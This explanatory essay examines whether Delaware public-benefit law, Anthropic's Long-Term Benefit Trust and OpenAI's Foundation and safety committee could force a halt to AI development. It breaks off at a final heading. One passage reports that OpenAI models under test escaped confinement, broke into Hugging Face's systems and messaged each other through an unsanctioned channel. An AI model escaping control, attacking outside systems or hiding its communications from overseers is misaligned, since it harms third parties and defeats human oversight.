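# Could Corporate Governance Force Anthropic or OpenAI to Halt?

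## Who can stop work at an AI company

Anthropic, which sells the Claude models, and OpenAI, which sells ChatGPT, are American companies that build large AI models. Each has given a say over its board to a body meant to put a public mission above profit. At Anthropic, this body is the Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect a majority of its directors. At OpenAI, it is a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, which controls the for-profit company and whose board has a Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

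Corporate governance is the set of rules that determines who picks a company's leaders and what those leaders may decide. It usually concerns few people besides investors, but it concerns more people at Anthropic and OpenAI because of the technology they build. When Anthropic announced the Trust, it wrote that AI might cause outsiders harms as grave as "fundamental threats to humanity". A halt can mean anything from holding back one finished model to ending the development of stronger ones. In either case, the halt would have to come about through ordinary company law.

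### From stockholder to staff

Both companies are chartered in Delaware. A charter, formally the certificate of incorporation, is a company's founding document. The bylaws are subordinate to it and set out procedures.

Stockholders elect the directors, normally every year, under the Delaware Code's *§ 211. Meetings of stockholders* and the sections that follow it. Each share carries one vote unless the charter provides otherwise, and by default the candidates with the most votes win, even without a majority. Stockholders can usually remove directors too, often without giving a reason. But according to Open Casebook, an online law textbook, day-to-day management belongs exclusively to the board, so a stockholder who thinks a product is dangerous can vote for different directors but cannot order anyone to withdraw it.

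The board's authority comes from the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, under which the directors manage the business or direct the people who do. They act by vote, so a director acting alone cannot give orders. Unless the charter or bylaws set other numbers, more than half of the directors must attend, and a majority of those present decides. On a board of seven, four directors can carry an ordinary decision against the other three, and if only four attend, three votes are enough.

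*The Delaware Way*, the State of Delaware's short guide to its company law, lists hiring and firing executives among the board's own business decisions. The chief executive hires and manages the employees. An order to stop training a model would therefore pass from a board vote to the chief executive, then to the heads of research, then to the engineers who run the computers. If the chief executive refuses, the board's remedy is to appoint someone else.

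Most decisions never reach that level. At OpenAI, an internal group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then the chief executive, Sam Altman, or his delegate decides whether the model is safe enough to release, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). A halt from above would usually overturn a decision already made lower down.

Directors also owe fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act loyally and carefully for the people or purpose they serve. Under the business judgment rule, Delaware judges seldom second-guess a decision that directors made carefully, in good faith and without a conflict of interest, even if it turns out badly. The rule covers a decision to stop work as well as a decision to continue.

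### Votes without money, and money without votes

By default, each share in a Delaware corporation carries one vote. The Delaware Code's *§ 151. Classes and series of stock* allows a charter to create classes of shares with full, limited or no voting power. A charter can also reserve certain board seats for one class to fill, in which case only that class votes on removing those directors without cause. It can also give some directors more votes than others.

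Anthropic has used this freedom heavily. Its filing created five classes of common stock, only one of them for sale, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, noted. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a late draft of the prospectus for its stock-market listing, sets out what each class does:

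- Class A shares, the ones the public can buy, carry one vote each.
- Class N shares have the same economic value but no general vote. Strategic business partners hold most of them.
- The single Class F share belongs to a company that the co-founders own, and it carries 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters.
- Class T stock belongs to the Trust and carries the right to elect and remove a majority of the directors.
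- Class E shares go to employees other than the co-founders and vote only on certain limited matters.

Classes F, T and E have no economic rights. Because of the Class F share, the founders' company would win a simple-majority vote on a general matter by 50.1 to 49.9 even if every other voter opposed it. An investor who bought every Class A share on the market could not elect any director against the founders' wishes, because the founders would outvote that investor on the minority seats and the Trust fills the rest.

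OpenAI's arrangement is simpler. The Foundation holds special control shares, also called Class N but unrelated to Anthropic's. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed to settle the state's review of its restructuring, the Foundation alone appoints the for-profit company's directors, and can remove them, as long as it keeps those shares. As at Anthropic, the size of a shareholder's stake does not determine its control. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, Microsoft held roughly 27% of the company when the restructuring closed in October 2025 and the Foundation held 26%, yet Microsoft has no right to appoint a director.

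### Three legal forms

Anthropic's and OpenAI's operating companies are both public benefit corporations (PBCs). Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*, a PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. In a traditional Delaware corporation, by contrast, decisions ultimately serve stockholder value, according to *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026).

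In a trust, trustees hold property and must use it for someone else's benefit or for a stated purpose. Anthropic's trustees hold voting stock, the company's Class T shares, as its lawyers and advisers described in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trust is a "purpose trust", which serves an aim rather than named people, and its aim is the same as Anthropic's.

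A nonprofit parent is a corporation without owners that controls a for-profit company. Its directors are responsible for a charitable mission rather than for investors' returns, and a state attorney general can act on behalf of the people the charity is meant to benefit. In OpenAI's case, those people are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

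### Three kinds of halt

A release delay keeps a finished model from customers while other work continues. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's SSC, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that the committee had formally requested two such delays. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, quotes his testimony.

A training pause temporarily stops work on a new, more capable model while existing products stay on sale. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training and testing as a model called Astra approached the level of hacking ability that OpenAI classifies as critical. The company restarted its largest training run on August 28.

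An open-ended stop pauses the development of more capable models, with no set end date, until the company meets some safety condition. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for judging dangerous capabilities, has a roughly similar provision for stopping further development once a model's capabilities reach a critical level.

The power to stop one kind of work, such as releasing models, does not necessarily include the power to stop another, such as training them, partly because of how the powers are worded. Under the California memorandum, the SSC can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". That clause does not mention training. A broader clause gives the committee oversight of "model development and deployment" and the right to approve company actions that bear on safety. The committee's lawyers could argue that this clause lets it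 stop a training run, but only the power over releases is explicit.

Blocking a release also differs from pausing training. A release happens on a particular date, and a committee can block it by withholding approval. Training runs for weeks or months, so pausing it means telling people to stop work already under way. A model can also be dangerous before its release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their confinement and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Withholding the models from customers would not have prevented this, because they were already running inside OpenAI. A training pause, however, does not stop the use of models already on sale.

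A board can order a two-week delay in one vote and wait out the complaints. An open-ended stop requires more, because it has to hold through later board meetings and elections. Whoever chooses the directors must keep choosing people who support it.

### What an order to halt needs

An order to halt work can succeed only if four conditions are met. The body giving it must have authority over that kind of halt, learn of the danger in time, and have members willing to act. The order must also survive the response of staff, investors and rivals.

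The SSC can itself require OpenAI to hold back a model, whereas Anthropic's Trust has to act through the company's board. Anthropic wrote that it expects the board, not the trustees, to make "the decisions of consequence" on the way to transformative AI. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit mandate in Anthropic's arrangements that the board decide whether to release a dangerous model. The board may not need one, because under Delaware's default rule it makes any business decision that the charter does not assign elsewhere. The practical worry is the delay if the board declined to halt, since the trustees would then have to remove directors, find replacements and wait for the new board to vote.

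It is harder to write rules that ensure directors know about a danger. Directors depend on what management tells them. The Delaware Code protects those who rely in good faith on officers' reports, though they are expected to read the reports critically. The Hugging Face incident shows how little information may reach them. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI's AI agents had been exchanging messages through an unsanctioned channel since May 12, and that a team noticed that month but did not understand what it meant. OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models were behind the attack, and did so only after Hugging Face had made it public. It is not known whether anyone told the SSC about the earlier failures. But for part of that period, the company did not understand the danger well enough to report it, so a right to information would not have helped.

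Whether the people with the power to halt work would use it depends on who they are. Trustees without shares in Anthropic lose no money by voting for a halt, as the design intends, but Frazier still called the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". At OpenAI, the concern is that most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company they oversee. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". But in September 2026 the Foundation's board also gained Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former Anthropic trustee. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that he saw a meaningful risk of catastrophic loss of control over AI "in the very near term". He has one vote on the SSC and only observes the company's board.

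The best-known evidence on whether a board's order to halt would survive opposition comes from OpenAI. Its board dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023. Four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety, so we can infer little from it about whether a board would halt work for safety reasons. Still, the episode is good evidence that a board can make a decision within its formal powers and be unable to enforce it. Competition adds to the pressure, since rivals can keep selling and hiring while one company halts. Directors who foresee all this may be unwilling to order a halt in the first place.

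### The two companies in December 2026

Anthropic is now a listed company. It priced its shares at $83 on November 18, 2026, began trading on Nasdaq the next day, and closed the offering on November 20. OpenAI remains private, and Altman said in September that it would not go public in 2026 (Revell, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*).

The Trust can fill four of Anthropic's seven board seats, but an empty seat carries no vote. In early October the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, counted one of the four as vacant and noted that the chief executive could break a tied vote under the charter then in force. OpenAI's own list has seven directors. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, reported that two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined in July 2026, which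 makes nine if nobody has since left.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Delaware PBC | Delaware PBC under a nonprofit parent |
| Controlling body | The Trust, for a majority of the board; the co-founders' company, for 50.1% of the general vote | OpenAI Foundation |
| Directors it chooses | The Trust: four of seven | All of them (nine by count) |
| Direct power to halt | None through the Trust's shares, which elect and remove directors | The SSC can halt a release; no express power over training |
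| Stock listed | Yes, on Nasdaq since November 19, 2026 | No |

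## What public-benefit law requires of directors

Directors who order a halt give up revenue, and stockholders may sue them for it. If directors refuse to halt, people who fear the technology may want to sue them instead. Both disputes would depend on the *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter of Delaware's General Corporation Law. Its eight sections (361 to 368) apply to Anthropic and to OpenAI's for-profit company, in addition to the law for all Delaware corporations.

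### The statute

Section 362 requires a PBC to name one or more specific public benefits in its charter. A public benefit is a good effect on people, communities or interests, other than stockholders in their role as stockholders. The definition includes a "reduction of negative effects", so holding back a dangerous model can count as producing a public benefit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, states the company's public benefit as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity in the long term.

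Under Section 365, directors' main duty is to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the charter. The section doesn't rank these interests or assign them weights. If a pause would cost stockholders $10 billion and lower the risk of a serious cyberattack by an unknown amount, the directors have to decide for themselves how to weigh the financial loss against the reduced risk.

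Outsiders have little legal power over that decision. Under § 365(b), directors do not owe a person a duty merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. Anthropic's charter purpose is to benefit humanity, but being an intended beneficiary does not give a person the right to sue.

The same subsection protects directors against stockholders. They satisfy their fiduciary duties if their decision about the balance is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The last test is easy to pass, because a decision meets it if some sensible person would approve, even if the judge thinks the directors chose wrongly.

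Section 365(c) adds two protections. Owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest over the balance. And if a director without a conflict gets the balance wrong, the mistake does not count as disloyalty or bad faith under the two rules that let a company excuse its directors from paying damages and cover their legal costs, unless the charter says otherwise. Delaware allows a charter to excuse careless decisions but not disloyal ones, so this second protection usually protects directors' own money.

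Section 366 requires a statement to stockholders at least every two years. It must cover the board's objectives for the public benefit, the standards it uses to measure progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of success. The board chooses the objectives and standards, and it need not publish the statement unless the charter or bylaws require it. Anthropic does more than the minimum. In its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), Anthropic undertakes to publish one every year, assesses itself against five aims, beginning with solving the technical problems of AI safety, and gives the closing commentary to the Trust. But the company still judges its own performance. Nevada's version of the form is stricter on this point because it defines the benefit as one assessed against a third party's standard (Fan and Nguyen, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, 2025).

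Section 367 limits who can sue to enforce the balance. The plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares on the day they sue. If the company is listed on a national exchange, the minimum is the lesser of 2% or shares worth $2 million.

Anthropic's listing greatly lowered the threshold for its stockholders. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) put the company's value at $1 trillion, so a 2% stake would be worth about $20 billion, ten thousand times the $2 million that now suffices. The SEC's *Statement of Changes in Beneficial Ownership* (2026) for Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, lists sales of 830,000 shares at about $90 to $92 each on November 27. At those prices, roughly 22,000 shares would meet the threshold. OpenAI is still private, so its stockholders need the full 2%.

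The remaining sections matter less here. They keep general corporation law in force for PBCs (§ 361), bar a nonprofit without stock from merging with a PBC (§ 363), require PBC stock certificates to be labeled as such (§ 364) and leave the law for other corporations unchanged (§ 368).

### If directors pause and stockholders sue

Suppose Anthropic's directors read test results showing that a model in training can break into well-defended networks. They vote to pause training for six months, and the share price falls by a third. An investment fund with $50 million of shares sues, arguing that the directors gave too little weight to stockholders' financial interests.

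The fund owns enough stock to sue. But it would probably have to bring a derivative suit, meaning one on the company's behalf, because the pause hurt shareholders only by hurting the company. In that case the fund must also have held shares when the board voted, and it must either ask the board to bring the claim or persuade the judge that asking would be pointless, a step at which many derivative suits end.

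If this suit survived, the judge would apply § 365(b), which protects directors whose decision was informed, disinterested, and one that a person of sound judgment could approve. The directors had read the results, and the minutes would ideally show that they also asked what a pause would cost and whether extra safeguards could replace it. Directors who owned shares lost money along with the fund, so a selfish motive would be hard to allege, except against a director with a large stake in a rival. The judge would very likely find that a person of sound judgment could have approved the pause, because the charter commits the company to responsible development.

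The fund might ask for damages or an order to restart the run. Either way, it would have to get past the same test, and even if it succeeded, the directors would probably owe nothing personally.

Directors could still lose this protection by acting too hastily. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's supreme court found directors liable after they approved the sale of their company at a two-hour meeting without studying the terms. A board that halted training based on a rumor would run a similar risk.

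An open-ended stop is easier to challenge than a six-month pause. Directors must balance competing interests, so if they recorded that they had given stockholders' financial interests no weight, the fund could argue that they had failed to do so. They would be safer recording the expected loss and explaining why the danger outweighed it. OpenAI's directors face less risk here because the company agreed with the attorneys general that directors would consider only its mission when making safety and security decisions.

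### If directors refuse and someone wants to compel them

Now suppose that the directors see the same test results and vote to keep training.

Customers, Anthropic researchers without shares, and hospitals that fear a cyberattack cannot sue to enforce the balancing requirement. The public-benefit subchapter also gives no role to state attorneys general. Their influence at OpenAI comes from the nonprofit that controls it.

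The Trust also seems unable to bring such a suit. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the Trust holds a single Class T share, which it cannot sell. One share is far less than 2% of the company and is very unlikely to have a market value of $2 million. The trustees would have to use their power over board seats instead. The OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI, so it easily meets the threshold, but it has little reason to sue because it can remove the directors.

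That leaves ordinary stockholders. A few worried employees could pool 22,000 Anthropic shares, so finding a plaintiff would not be hard. (The Trust's own agreement has separate rules on who may sue to enforce it.)

The plaintiffs' difficulty is that § 365(b) now protects the directors' refusal to stop. The directors would argue that they had studied the results, added safeguards and concluded that stopping would give the lead to less careful rivals. Anthropic's founders have held something like this view from the start. The outside lawyers who designed the Trust wrote in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that the founders believe the company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. Even someone who thinks that argument badly mistaken might find it hard to say that no sensible person would accept it.

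The plaintiffs would have a stronger case with evidence of a bad process, such as management never showing the board the results, or a director standing to collect a large payment on the model's release date. They could also invoke the separate duty of oversight, which requires directors of every Delaware corporation to set up some way of learning about serious risks and not to ignore clear warnings. But courts find a breach of that duty only where directors acted in bad faith, and a board that discussed the warning and decided to accept the risk has usually done enough.

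If the plaintiffs won anyway, a judge would have to decide what to order. An order to pause training would need to specify which runs must stop, for how long, and what result would allow them to resume. Judges in business cases avoid running companies, so an order for the directors to reconsider with full information seems more likely. Even an expedited case takes weeks, and the training run could finish in that time.

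Section 365(b) makes a court unlikely to intervene, which helps directors who want to pause but hinders anyone who wants to force a pause.

### How much the form adds

In an ordinary Delaware corporation, where stockholder value comes first in the end, the directors in the first case would have less protection.

*eBay v. Newmark* (2010) is the usual example. eBay owned more than a quarter of Craigslist, the classified-advertising site, whose two controlling stockholders ran it largely as a community service. To preserve that culture after their deaths, they adopted a "poison pill", a device that makes it ruinously expensive for an outsider to buy more shares. The Court of Chancery struck it down. The judge reasoned that because the two had chosen a for-profit corporation, they could not use its powers to defend a mission that openly disregarded stockholders' wealth.

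The ruling was narrower than its reputation suggests, since the court did not order Craigslist to charge for its free listings. Under the business judgment rule, an ordinary company's board could also pause a dangerous model by pointing to the lawsuits, new regulation and lost customers that an accident would bring. But its directors would be in trouble if they admitted to pausing the model even though this would make stockholders permanently poorer. A PBC's directors can admit this, and it may be the real reason for a halt over catastrophic risk, because much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people outside the company.

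The sale of Twitter shows the same pressure on a whole company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that Twitter's directors might have distrusted Elon Musk as the owner of a public forum, but that his 2022 offer was so far above their advisers' valuation that refusing it would have breached their duties. That is a strong reading of the law, since in *Paramount v. Time* (1989) Delaware's supreme court let a board turn down a rich offer to pursue its own long-term plan. That plan still had to be for the stockholders' benefit, whereas a PBC's board may also consider how a buyer would affect everyone else. If a paused AI company received a high bid from someone who intended to restart training, its directors could give that intention as their reason for refusing.

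### Leaving the form

A company can also stop being a PBC. The current subchapter requires no special vote for this, so the general rule on charter amendments in § 242 applies: the board proposes the change, and holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock approve it. A merger into an ordinary corporation requires the same majority. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) still required a two-thirds vote, in a section on "votes required", but the legislature removed that requirement in 2020.

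By default, a company can give up public-benefit status through a charter amendment that the board proposes and a stockholder majority approves, though its charter can set stricter requirements. The Anthropic co-founders' company holds 50.1% of the vote, so under the default rule it could approve the amendment alone. The board would have to propose it first, however, and the Trust elects most of the board. At OpenAI, the Foundation could replace directors who proposed giving up the status.

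If Anthropic did give up its public-benefit status, the Trust's directors could keep their seats, but they would owe the ordinary duties described in *eBay v. Newmark*. They would have to defend any costly pause as good for stockholders in the long run.

xAI, Musk's AI company, shows how little the label can mean when nobody independent sits on the board. It began in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation with Musk as its only director, according to Fan and Nguyen. No other director was there to object if Musk neglected the public benefit or proposed to drop it.

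A company can also loosen its commitment by rewording it. Willison (2026), a software developer, read Anthropic's old charters and found that the stated benefit in 2021 was the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions use the current phrase about humanity's long-term benefit. Neither wording would settle whether to stop a training run. OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured. In an interview for *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), Harvard law professor Jesse Fried played this down because the attorneys general still oblige the Foundation to attend to safety. If Fried is right, OpenAI's firmest obligation comes from its agreement with the attorneys general, and its status as a PBC adds little.

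### Whether the form binds anyone

Few corporate-law scholars doubt that the public-benefit form gives directors useful legal protection. They disagree more about whether directors will use it. In its prospectus, Anthropic says it is "required" to balance interests, while its outside lawyers wrote that the form "allows" the board to pursue profit and mission together. The statute does require balancing, but "allows" is closer to how the law works in practice because the duty is hard to enforce.

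Gadinis sees value in the corporate form as a defense against a sale like Twitter's, but wrote in lecture slides from July 2026 that it "confers discretion without directing its exercise" (Gadinis, 2026). In a Fortune essay published just after Anthropic's filing, Gadinis (2026) argued that the company's mission "needs machinery". Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. That test has hardly begun. The other listed PBCs, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller, and the Court of Chancery's first decision addressing PBCs is recent; Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues reported it in 2026.

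Research by Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School provides some of the best evidence for doubting that directors will sacrifice stockholder value when the law lets them. *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), written with Lucian Bebchuk, argues that directors' pay and careers give them little reason to do so. *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (2021), which the two wrote with Kobi Kastiel, examines more than 100 sales of companies to private-equity buyers in states whose laws allowed directors to consider employees and communities. The directors negotiated gains for stockholders, executives and themselves, but obtained very little for anyone else.

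Those laws only permitted directors to consider other interests, and the companies had made no founding promise about safety, so the finding may not fully apply to Anthropic. But it suggests that changing directors' legal duties will achieve little if the same people still choose and reward them. *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier, 2026), a conversation with Tallarita about the listing, also covers what could make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit.

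Fried worries about the opposite danger, that people with a mission will use their power and make things worse. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes a "deep and potentially unmanageable tension" in companies that raise billions from investors and then let other people override them. The paper's precedent is Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it accepted independent directors with power to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the license of the company's Israeli partner. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and American state pension funds withdrew investments. The next year, as Gioino recounted, Unilever overrode the directors and gave the partner permanent rights, which they had tried to prevent. The directors' powers came from the terms of the takeover,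 so the episode does not test Delaware's statute, but it does show that an owner with enough at stake found a way around directors whose authority looked secure on paper.

Fan and Nguyen propose changing the law to require AI startups to have a safety committee on the board. This could make it harder for directors to claim they had never seen the evidence. But under § 365, they could still review it and continue training.

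## How Anthropic's trust could bring about a halt

Delaware law leaves the choice between pausing and continuing to a company's directors, so Anthropic's Trust can influence that choice mainly by choosing most of the directors. The trustees cannot order anyone at Anthropic to stop work. If they wanted a halt and management did not, they would have to use the four seats they fill to build a board majority that agreed with them.

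### From the trustees to an order

Suppose the trustees conclude that a model in training is too dangerous to develop further, but the chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to continue with extra safeguards.

The trustees first have to agree. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the Trust has five seats, one of them vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus, and that the trustees choose new trustees by majority vote. If the same rule covers their decisions about directors, three of the four trustees must agree, so any two can block a decision.

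The trustees would then probably talk to the directors they had elected. Those directors owe their duties to the company, so the trustees can try to persuade them but not instruct them. It would also be unwise to make a new candidate promise to vote for a pause, because the law protects directors only if their decision is informed.

If persuasion fails, the trustees can use the Class T share to remove directors and elect others. Under Delaware's default rules, the sole holder of a class of stock can usually do this by signing a document, without calling a meeting, so a removal might take a day. Finding successors takes longer, because candidates would have to be willing to join a board during a dispute. Once elected, they would need time to study the test results and work out what a pause would cost.

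If four directors on a full board favor a pause, they can order it. If Amodei refused to carry out the order, the same four could dismiss him as chief executive. He would still be a director and could keep voting against the pause, because he holds one of the three seats filled by the general stockholder vote, which the founders' company controls.

A release delay is the hardest halt for the trustees to get by changing the board, because the release may be only days away when they hear about the danger. They have a better chance of getting a training pause or an open-ended stop, because both leave them more time.

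The trustees may not have to remove any directors, because directors who can lose their seats have a reason to take the trustees seriously. Anthropic had this kind of influence in mind when it announced the Trust in 2023, giving the example that leaders would have an incentive to evaluate future models carefully for catastrophic risks instead of putting a first-to-market release above everything else. But directors will worry about removal only if they think the Trust could remove them and win the vote that followed.

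### Limits on the trustees' authority

Accounts of the Trust's powers differ. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the Trust as able to block important decisions. The article appeared four days before Anthropic made its prospectus public. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives a narrower description, in which the Trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" company directors and its stock carries no other vote on matters put to stockholders generally.

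The first version of the prospectus also explicitly denied the Trust and its trustees any authority over day-to-day management or the setting of strategy, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. Whether to train a stronger model is surely a question of strategy, so it lies outside the trustees' authority. (The Trust does have a say over some of the company's risk reports, which comes from Anthropic's safety policy and not from the Class T share.)

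The trustees also have a duty of their own, which goes beyond minimizing risk. Anthropic said in 2023 that they must use their powers to ensure that the company responsibly balances profit against the public interest. A trustee who favors a halt therefore has to believe that the directors are getting this balance wrong. Another trustee could take the same danger just as seriously and conclude in good faith that Anthropic should continue, because a less careful rival would otherwise take the lead.

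A private contract may have restricted the trustees further. In the charter in force before the listing, loops found references to a "Voting Agreement" that the Trust had apparently signed, and thought it might require the trustees to choose directors in certain ways. Such agreements usually end when a company lists its shares, but it is not clear whether this one did.

### How the Trust came to fill four seats

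The Trust began as a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" in the documents for Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and in the meantime Anthropic had lawyers and academics look for weaknesses in the design. This led to the present Trust, which the company created, with its own class of stock, when it closed its third large round.

Anthropic gave the Trust its power in stages. The number of directors the Trust could elect would grow as time passed and the company raised money, and it was to elect a majority within four years in any event. Anthropic said it phased in this power because it wanted to be able to correct an experimental design, and because it thought a young company works best with few people to consult, while checks matter more as the company's effects on society grow.

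The Trust has had the right to fill four of the seven board seats since February 2026, according to Zinner. It filled the last of the four in mid-April, when Anthropic announced that the Trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Jay Kreps, another of the Trust's directors, resigned in May, and the Trust had not replaced him by early October. So the Trust's directors made up a majority of a full board for less than seven weeks.

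The seat was still empty in late October. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch article about the prospectus, names the six directors then in office. Combined with loops's account of who elected whom, the board looks like this:

| Director | Background | Who fills the seat |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive and co-founder | General stockholder vote |
| Daniela Amodei | President, co-founder and chair of the board | General stockholder vote |
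| Yasmin Razavi | Partner at Spark Capital, an investment firm | General stockholder vote |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix, lead independent director | The Trust |
| Chris Liddell | Former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors | The Trust |
| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of Novartis | The Trust |
| Vacant since May 2026 | | The Trust |

(Before the listing, the preferred stockholders, meaning the investors from earlier funding rounds, elected Razavi. That right ended when the general vote took over all three seats outside the Trust's control.)

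The Trust had been slow before. In an online exchange titled *The Time article is materially wrong about a bunch of stuff*, one participant worried that the Trust had waited much longer than a few months to make an appointment it was already entitled to, and that it had only three members for a long time. Another replied that there was no deadline and that taking a few months to find the right person was fine. That is fair for an ordinary appointment, but the Trust has a majority of one at best, so it loses that majority whenever one of its seats is empty.

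### The designated seat

The Trust cannot freely choose all four of its directors, one of whom is a "designated" director. According to 凤凰网, when the Trust fills this seat or removes the person in it without cause, meaning without alleging misconduct, the nominating committee of Anthropic's board can withhold its approval and send the decision to a vote of the company's employees, presumably through their Class E shares. Zinner also notes an additional approval requirement for one of the four seats. This may be why Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that the Trust "generally" elects and removes its directors.

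If the designated director opposed a pause, the trustees would have to remove the director without cause, because disagreeing with them about a training run is not misconduct. The nominating committee, whose members include Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, could object. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report carried by KSL, explains that Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but Anthropic is exempt because the Trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company". In a dispute between the trustees and management, Amodei would therefore help decide whether the trustees' choice went to the staff.

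There is a decent argument for such a rule. Four or five trustees, whom no stockholder elects, might panic over a misleading test result or pursue a cause of their own. Anthropic's employees know the technology, and many of them can judge whether an alarm is justified. Asking them is better than letting management reject the trustees' choice outright.

But the rule also weakens the Trust when it most needs its power. Employees own stock that could fall sharply if the company stopped developing stronger models. They would also have to vote on a decision the company might not be able to explain safely, for example if the reason were a newly discovered way to attack widely used software. A vote of the whole staff would take time and almost certainly become public. TechCrunch compared the arrangement to the 2023 staff revolt at OpenAI and suggested that Anthropic had built that kind of employee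 power into its rules. The comparison is apt, though Anthropic's staff might well side with the trustees, since many joined the company because they were worried about AI.

### Counting the votes

Assume that the two Amodeis and Razavi all oppose a training pause. (If Dario Amodei supported it, he could order it himself.) Assume also that every director attends and that Delaware's default majority rule applies.

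| Situation | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full board; all four Trust directors support the pause | 4 | 3 | The board orders the pause |
| Full board; one Trust director opposes it | 3 | 4 | Work continues |
| The Trust removes that director but has no successor yet | 3 | 3 | Tie; work continues |
| The Trust fills the seat with someone who supports the pause | 4 | 3 | The board orders the pause |
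| The opposing director holds the designated seat, and employees vote to keep that person | 3 | 4 | Work continues |
| One Trust seat is empty, as in October 2026; the other three Trust directors support the pause | 3 | 3 | Tie; work continues |

If the employees side with management, the Trust can be sure of only three votes out of seven, however many directors it replaces. It then has to win over one of the other four. The designated director is the most likely to agree, since the Trust chose that person. Razavi, an investor, might also support a short pause if she thought an accident would cost more. But the Trust would have less power than if it could replace every director who disagreed, and the designated director could insist on a shorter or narrower pause.

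The empty seat creates a similar problem now, because Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan could only tie the vote even if all three wanted a pause. The trustees could fix this by filling the seat, unless it is the designated one. In that case, the nominating committee could send each candidate to the employees, and the board would stay at three against three in the meantime.

A motion fails if the vote is tied, so a tie leaves things as they are. This helps management, because training continues unless someone stops it. But if the board had already ordered a pause with no end date, a tie would help the Trust, because a motion to restart training would fail.

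A tie-breaking vote could matter here. Under the pre-listing charter, loops reported, the chief executive could break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote. If Amodei opposed a motion to pause training, a tied motion would fail with or without his tie-breaking vote. But if the board split three to three on lifting an existing pause, he could break the tie and allow training to resume. He could also break a tie to approve a contract for computing power for the next model. He presumably could not break a tie over his own dismissal, because of the conflict, but a tie would leave him in office anyway.

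It is unclear whether this rule survived the listing. loops expected Anthropic to amend its charter again just before the offering closed, and Anthropic did adopt a new one. TechCrunch's account of the new rules, as 凤凰网 relays it, covers what happens when the founders disagree on how to vote their special share, but mentions no tie-break for the board.

The default rule requires four directors to be present at a board meeting, whether one counts the seven seats or the six directors in office. With only three directors of its own, the Trust could not be sure of a meeting, because the other three could stay away. A fourth would give the Trust another vote and also let its directors meet without the others. Anthropic's bylaws may, however, set different rules on attendance and on who can call a meeting.

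### What the trustees learn, and when

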